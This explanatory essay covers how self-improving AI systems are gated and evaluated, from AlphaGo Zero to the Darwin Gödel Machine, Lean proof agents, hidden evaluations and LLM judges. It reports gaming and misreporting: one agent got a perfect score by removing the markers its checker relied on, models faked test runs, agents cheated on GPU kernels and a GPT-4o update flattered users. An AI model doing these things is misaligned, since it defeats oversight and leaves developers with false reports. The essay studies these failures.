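MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, with a smaller network. Its play kept improving as search time increased to ten seconds per move, though it had trained with about a tenth of a second. On 57 Atari video games, longer searches helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

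Superhuman Go thus does not require a perfect simulator, but MuZero's environment still supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the true result of every game. Like AlphaZero, MuZero had no gate, but Schrittwieser and colleagues measured its strength in real games against AlphaZero.

A gate could work with players that use a learned model of the game, as long as the match followed the real rules. It would fail if the match took place inside a player's learned model. A candidate that wrongly predicted a win from certain positions could steer towards them and be credited with wins it would not have earned in a real game.

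### An opponent of the right strength

Go also makes it easy to find a suitable opponent, because the candidate can play the incumbent directly. Suppose the gate instead tested every player against one fixed program, and the incumbent already beat that program 99% of the time. A candidate 35 Elo points stronger would be expected to win about 99.2%, which is less than one extra win over 400 games. Each player would need more than 20,000 games against the fixed program to show the difference about as clearly as a 400-game direct match.

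Outside games, developers have to build this adjustment themselves. Wei and colleagues reward their model for inserting bugs that it can repair only some of the time. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid bug is

r = 1 − 1.8s  for 0 < s < 1

and −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A bug that the model repairs 10% of the time earns 0.82, and one that it repairs 90% of the time earns −0.62. The bugs can therefore get harder as the model gets better at repairing them. This worked better than training the model on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier rounds. In Go, self-play adjusts the difficulty without a special reward.

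### Diplomacy and the choice of partners

Diplomacy has rules as definite as Go's, but a program's success against itself is much weaker evidence of its strength. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. Players have to cooperate to make progress, although only one can win outright. In no-press Diplomacy, they cannot talk and have to coordinate through their moves.

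Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA through self-play without any human games. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and kinds of move. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

In tests of the seven-player game, one copy of a program played against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally strong, each copy would score 14.3% on average. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games, and HumanDNVI-NPU started with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

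| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues think that the training runs settled on different conventions. For two players to attack a third together, one has to order the attack and the other has to order support for exactly that attack. Several arrangements may work equally well, but a player trained on one fails to coordinate with partners trained on another.

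A gate that placed one candidate among six copies of the incumbent would therefore keep whichever program was in place first. Between DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU, it would reject whichever was the candidate. With DORA as the incumbent, it would reject even a DORA from another training run. These results would be correct for the games played but would be little guide to how a program does with other partners.

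In two-player zero-sum games such as Go, idealised self-play provably leads to an unexploitable player. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee does not hold when success depends on cooperating with people, even with unlimited computing power.

Their own program, Diplodocus, combines self-play with a model of human play. It chooses moves to maximise

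u − λ × D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score, π is the program's strategy, τ is a strategy learned from human games, and D measures how far apart the two are. The constant λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. In a tournament with people, one version of Diplodocus scored 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA scored 13% and came 32nd.

### Cheap and repeatable games

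The Diplomacy tournament also shows how much harder testing becomes when games need human players. Sixty-two people played 200 games, 50 for each of four programs. Diplodocus scored 27%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the leading human scored 25%, with a standard error of 6. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that these results cannot establish which was better.

The researchers also had to deal with problems that don't arise in a match between two saved networks. They paid players by the hour so that nobody could earn more by secretly cooperating. The company that ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, and the researchers had to correct this partway through.

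If AlphaGo Zero's gate had been limited to 50 games, an equally strong candidate would have won more than 55% of them about 24% of the time. Over 700 checkpoints, that could mean around 170 lucky promotions, instead of 14 with the gate it actually used. Saved Go programs don't learn from their games or get tired, as people do, so they can keep playing until the result is clear enough.

Training needs far more games than testing does. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run. A person playing one game per hour, day and night, would need about 560 years to play that many.

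### What AlphaGo Zero showed about rapid self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky used that speed as evidence in an older dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a sudden and very large rise in the abilities of one AI system. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), he argued that the program supported his side. As he understood it, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies to matter more than a system's basic design, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them. Yudkowsky thought this showed that very fast gains were possible even without a system redesigning itself.

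Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, powerful tool for a narrow task. Computers have long been superhuman at narrow tasks such as sorting lists, but these tools had not added up to a system that could do most of the work in an economy. Programmers usually solve problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways. He therefore saw AlphaGo Zero as little evidence that a few such tools would eventually be enough to build that system, or that the team that found the last one would overtake everyone else.

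Yudkowsky's argument comes closer to being about external verdicts, though neither argument is mainly about them. He concedes that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play" but answers that people still took centuries to learn it. This is a fair reply to the view that clear rules alone explain how fast AlphaGo Zero learned, since human players had clear results too. But they could not play millions of fast simulated games, so the comparison does not separate the effect of AlphaGo Zero's design from the effect of that much practice.

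Yudkowsky also considers a possible defence for Hanson, that the real world contains many facts which are hard to learn however fast a system thinks. He doubts it, but Go offers the least evidence on this point. The rules and moves determine the result of every Go game, so AlphaGo Zero could learn everything it needed without observing anything outside the game. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about software. Someone who could only experiment with a programming language might learn all its details, but not the knowledge contained in real projects.

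Hanson's objection concerns breadth. He does not discuss how to test a broad system, but his argument suggests a difficulty for gating. The result of a match covers everything a Go player is supposed to do, whereas a system that does many kinds of work needs many tests, and someone has to decide how much each should count. Language models have since shown that one general design can handle a much wider range of tasks than Hanson's examples, which favours Yudkowsky's view of simple designs. But they began by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that a system can do without accumulated human knowledge.

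## Acceptance tests where no rulebook decides

A coding agent or a chatbot never reaches anything like the final position of a Go game, which the rules can score, so its developers need other ways to judge it. A proof checker is the closest substitute for the rules, because it applies fixed logic to a finished proof. Software tests are automatic too, but people write them and sometimes get them wrong. Human voters judge only what they notice in an answer. A language model that grades another model's work may share that model's weaknesses, and a system that assesses its own changes has no outside check.

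### Proof checkers

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will make it more successful. This would be the strictest possible gate, but such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another.

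*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence. Its framework separates the search for changes from the test that confirms them, and spreads a limited risk of error over the whole series of changes. The simplest way to apply this to AlphaGo Zero is to divide a total risk of 5% equally among 700 matches, which leaves about 0.007% for each. A candidate would then need 239 wins in 400 games instead of 221, and one with a true win rate of 55% would pass about 3% of the time instead of 48%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between false promotions, missed improvements and the amount of testing required.

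Current systems use proof checkers more modestly, to mark solutions to mathematical problems. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and working methods, and scored each version by how many theorems it proved. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checked the proofs. The agents could not edit the checking software, which verified every proof again instead of relying on their reports of success, and rejected any proof that used Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

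Lean's verdict on a proof is about as reliable as the score of a Go game, but someone still has to choose the problems. Li and colleagues used 76 at a time. Once the best agent was solving more than 30% overall, they replaced some of the problems that every agent in a generation had solved. On a separate set of 244 problems that played no part in selection, the solve rate rose from 12.7% for the first agent to 45.1% after 15 generations. It did not rise steadily, because the program selected agents by their scores on the current problems. In a comparison run that kept the same problems throughout, the better of two agents tested reached 32.0%. Luck on the 244 problems is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but they compared only one run of each kind.

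Replacing problems also makes scores from different generations hard to compare, so Li and colleagues multiply each score by a difficulty coefficient. When the problems change, the best agent attempts the new set, and the coefficient grows by the ratio of its old score to its new one. If the agent solved 40% of the old set and solves 32% of the new one, the coefficient grows by a factor of 1.25. It rose from 1 to 3.17 over the run. The best agent's score on the old set probably included some luck, and the formula counts the loss of that luck as extra difficulty. Adding up rating gaps in self-play has the same weakness.

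A valid proof may also prove the wrong statement. An agent could weaken a theorem, or change a definition it depends on, and then prove the altered version. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a project to build large mathematical theories in Lean, guards against this with a digital fingerprint of every existing statement. A review program recomputes the fingerprints whenever the agents stop, and rejects their work if any have changed. Telling the agents not to change the statements would protect them less well, because an agent may change one by accident and a check of the source text can miss the change.

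### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces proof of improvement with a coding benchmark. Each agent is a language model plus a program that gives the model instructions and tools. Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and let each agent rewrite the program. They scored the agents mainly on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests.

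The system starts with one agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts the benchmark tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

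A new agent does not have to beat its parent in this loop. A low score makes it less likely to become a parent, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance. Choosing the best agent is therefore separate from choosing which one to develop further, much as Dorus Peelen had proposed for Leela Chess Zero.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The final agent could edit parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and choose among them. The score dropped twice along its line of descent, so a gate that required each agent to beat its parent would have cut off that line.

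Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the archive, in which each new agent modified the latest working one. It did worse, because one bad change made every later change harder. This version also had no gate and kept any agent that could still edit code, however low its score, so the comparison does not show whether an archive works better than a single incumbent that candidates have to beat.

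Testing was expensive, and a run took about two weeks. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. Only agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to 200 tasks. A score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 60 tasks and 3.5 with 200. The 30-point gain is far too large to be luck, but chance could easily determine the order of two agents with similar scores.

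The selection effect is easier to see on Polyglot, a second benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, which is about a third smaller.

Much of the improvement was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's result, although Polyglot was not used to select it. With a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

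These results show that the agents became better at coding, and Zhang and colleagues assume that this also makes them better at improving themselves, since self-improvement is also a coding task. They have some evidence for this, because progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes. But Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

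The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solved 7 of 10 tasks and its descendants 12 of 30, while another solved 5 of 10 and its descendants 24 of 30. The combined rates are 47.5% and 72.5%, so the second agent is more likely to become a parent, even though the first, with its higher score, would have won a gating match.

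An agent can also use the archive to help decide what to change. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare two agents' attempts at the same task, before it edits its code. This raised a small language model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a different goal, which was for the agents to find a way to stop their language model from faking tool use. When an agent had been working on a task for a long time, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a successful run of a project's tests without running them.

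Each agent attempted three tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. It could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use, and then up to one more for actually using tools. To detect invented tool use, the agent's program put special markers in its log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the checking program counted the text as an imitation of a tool.

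One agent scored 1.67 by improving its logs and handling invented tool use, for example by removing it from the model's text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had stopped adding the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the checking program had nothing to find even though the model could still be inventing tool use.

A gate that used this score would have promoted the perfect scorer over the agent that had made real progress. The agents could not see the checking program, and Zhang and colleagues report more cheating when it was visible. But hiding the program was not enough to prevent cheating, because the markers it relied on were in code that the agents could edit. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping everything that determines the score outside the editable part of the system.

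Someone had to examine the change and understand why it had raised the score, because no one could detect the problem from the score alone. A gating match in Go makes this work unnecessary.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The main runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82 of 138, or one in six of the whole set) had tests that rejected working solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

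If a test rejects every sensible solution, the incumbent and the candidate both fail, and the problem can't show which is better. Such problems mattered less to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored 50% and still had plenty of sound problems left to solve. They matter much more near the top. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a programmer who solved every problem without a known flaw would score about 84%.

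If a gate used these tests, the flaws could also lead it to promote a version that remembered more over one that programmed better. A test may require a detail that the bug report does not mention, and a model that saw the original repair during training could reproduce that detail from memory. OpenAI's other objection to the benchmark was that models had seen some of its problems.

### Hidden evaluations

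Some developers hide the deciding scores from the system being tested. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which improves an agent that does tasks such as training a model to reach a target. The agent sees a public score while it works and submits one solution per task. AIDE² then scores that solution on data the agent has never seen, and the agent's grade is the average of these private scores. Another agent proposes rewrites of the current best version, and a rewrite replaces it only if it earns a higher grade. Every version gets the same budget, so a rewrite cannot win by having a larger one.

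The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of an agent the company's engineers had developed over two years. The system accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

The private scores are hidden only from the agent that does the tasks. The agent that writes the changes sees the grades of earlier versions, and the system selects among 99 rewrites by the same measure, so it can still favour rewrites that happen to suit these tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the results on four benchmarks from outside the loop. The final agent equalled or beat the engineers' agent on all four. However, the incumbent accepted at step 47 did better than the final agent on two of them, even though two later promotions had raised the grade.

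The tests also included a check for cheating. The agents wrote programs for graphics processors and saw how much faster each ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs to see how much of the gain remained. The rate of cheating fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The last two figures differ by three cases out of only 38, so the fall from 55% is better evidence that selecting on the hidden grade had not encouraged cheating.

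AIDE² has no safety margin like AlphaGo Zero's 55% threshold, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade can derail the search. A mistaken promotion does more harm in AIDE² because the next rewrite starts from the promoted version's code, whereas AlphaGo Zero continued training from the latest network regardless of the evaluation result. The lucky grade also becomes the score to beat, so the system may reject later versions that are better.

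Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent should take over writing the changes. They gave the job to the version from step 47 in three runs and to the engineers' agent in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which was better. This ability matters most for continued self-improvement, but it was the hardest to test because more runs would have cost too much.

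*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses separate tasks to choose an agent and to report its score. On one benchmark, agents are chosen on 48 problems and the winner is scored on 100 others. The paper's method predicts which code changes will help before running them. Its chosen agents averaged 87.0% over twelve runs, compared with 85.1% for the Huxley–Gödel method, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. Separating the tasks removes the bias from choosing the highest scorer, but the remaining noise can easily hide a small improvement.

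### Human votes

Many chatbot tasks have no automatic test. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects votes instead. A visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo-style ratings. The voters are independent of both models, but they may prefer a longer or friendlier answer and often cannot tell whether its facts are right.

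*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, criticises how some companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest would score about two standard errors above its true rating by luck. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them train models for the kinds of questions its visitors ask.

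LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors. It also argued that testing more versions was not unfair to companies that tested fewer, since every developer was free to submit more, and that such tests help developers find the models people prefer. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to please voters. New votes after a release can also correct a lucky rating, but they cannot correct for a model that developers have adapted to voters' tastes. Meta promoted Llama 4 with the second-place rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked around 32nd.

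OpenAI had a similar problem when it used people's reactions to decide on a release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The users in the trial had compared the two versions fairly, but their short-term preferences were a poor measure of which assistant was better.

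### Judges that are models

Developers can collect many more verdicts by replacing the voters with a language model, but then they need to know how well the model judges. Iacob and colleagues use the fact that some judges are easier to test than the work they judge. For example, there is no benchmark for grading a newly written scientific paper, but a reviewer's decisions can be compared with the real decisions on existing papers.

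Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine improves writers and reviewers together. It divides the search into periods and keeps the reviewer fixed during each one, so all the writers in that period face the same standard. Meanwhile, it tests new reviewers on a fixed set of human decisions, called the anchor. At the end of the period, a new reviewer takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current one. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

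To allow for luck, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy instead of the raw figures. Each estimate is a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% confidence under a simple statistical model. It is about 53% for a reviewer that is right in 8 of 10 cases and about 67% for one that is right in 75 of 100, so the reviewer with more evidence wins despite its lower raw score. Iacob and colleagues also show that if every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the truth, the reviewer with the highest estimate can be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces.

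The results on paper writing suggest that the method is promising but its verdicts are weak. Four automatic reviewers assessed papers by two writers that had used about the same amount of computing. One writer had evolved with a fixed reviewer and the other with changing ones.

| Reviewer | Accepted with fixed reviewer | Accepted with changing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% |
| HyperAgents | 12% | 43% |
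| Huxley–Gödel | 64% | 81% |
| Red Queen | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four reviewers accepted more papers from the writer that had faced changing reviewers, so its advantage does not depend on a single reviewer. But acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 2% to 81% depending on the reviewer, a much larger difference than the one between the two writers. No human reviewers read the papers, so the higher acceptance rate does not establish that the science was better.

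The choice of graders mattered even more for mathematical proofs. The best prover from the Red Queen system averaged 4.33 points out of 7 with three automatic graders, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. But one of those graders came from the same search as the prover, and without it the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

Automatic reviewers can also favour work by other models. The reviewer from the Huxley–Gödel search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To counter this, the Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions. However, the method treats each of the old reviewer's acceptances in the collection as a mistake, although some of those papers may have deserved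 acceptance.

A learned judge is easier to trust when it only supplements an objective test. In a coding experiment, the Red Queen system guided its search with both software tests and an evolving code reviewer. Its agent passed 82.1% of coding tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent whose search had used the tests alone. Tests determined both scores, so the improvement does not depend on the reviewer's opinion.

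### When a system judges its own changes

Chojecki analyses what happens to self-improvement when the verdicts become noisy. A simplified calculation with the quantities he uses shows the main effect. If an update moves the system by a step of size η, the expected gain in ability is roughly

gain = ηρg² − ½Lη²(ρ²g² + σ_G² + σ_V²)

Here g is how fast ability rises in the best direction, and ρ is how well the verdicts point in that direction. σ_G² is the noise in the system's attempts, σ_V² is the noise in the verdicts, and L is how quickly the best direction changes.

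Suppose g and L are 1, and ρ and η are 0.5. If the two kinds of noise add up to 2, the expected gain is −0.03, so the average update makes the system slightly worse. Better verdicts that reduced the noise to 0.5 would raise the gain to 0.16. With the original noise, reducing the step size η to 0.2 would raise it to 0.055. Smaller steps can therefore often overcome noise, but progress is slower. If ρ is zero or negative, as with the missing markers, even perfectly consistent verdicts do not improve the system.

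The analysis suggests that a system will struggle to judge its own work. When the same model produces and assesses an answer, its judgments are about as noisy as its answers, and Chojecki expects self-correction to stall in most such cases. He recommends combining several judges or using an outside check, such as running any code the model writes.

ELITE, which Ren and colleagues built to avoid "evaluate-and-select", seems at first to contradict this. In each round, a language model proposes seven changes and implements each in a separate copy of the current agent. It then reads the seven programs, decides which changes fit together and writes one new agent that combines them. The model makes these decisions without using any task results. A few automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs and can use its tools.

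Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with other ways to choose the next version. Tests drawn from a set of 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks guided some of the searches, and none of the searches used the other two benchmarks.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Best of seven by test results | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
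| Best of seven by the model's judgement | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

Choosing by test results gave the highest score on the benchmark that supplied the tests, but ELITE did better on the other two. This suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine had partly adapted to its test tasks. Such adaptation cannot fully explain the uneven gains, because ELITE also improved far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, although it used no results from SWE-bench Pro. Changes to the surrounding program may raise scores more on that benchmark. The two best-of-seven figures come from single runs, so small differences between them and ELITE are weak evidence.

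The last row of the table fits Chojecki's analysis better. Without the automatic checks, the final agent was worse than the starting one on two of the three benchmarks and no better on the third. The model's judgement worked only when combined with an outside check, even though that check only confirmed that the program ran. ELITE also needed much less testing. A run took about five hours and cost $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

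The checks could not measure whether an agent that ran was also better. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, ELITE accepted five new versions, two of which scored lower than the version before. The system could not detect either drop, and the researchers found them only by running the benchmark afterwards.
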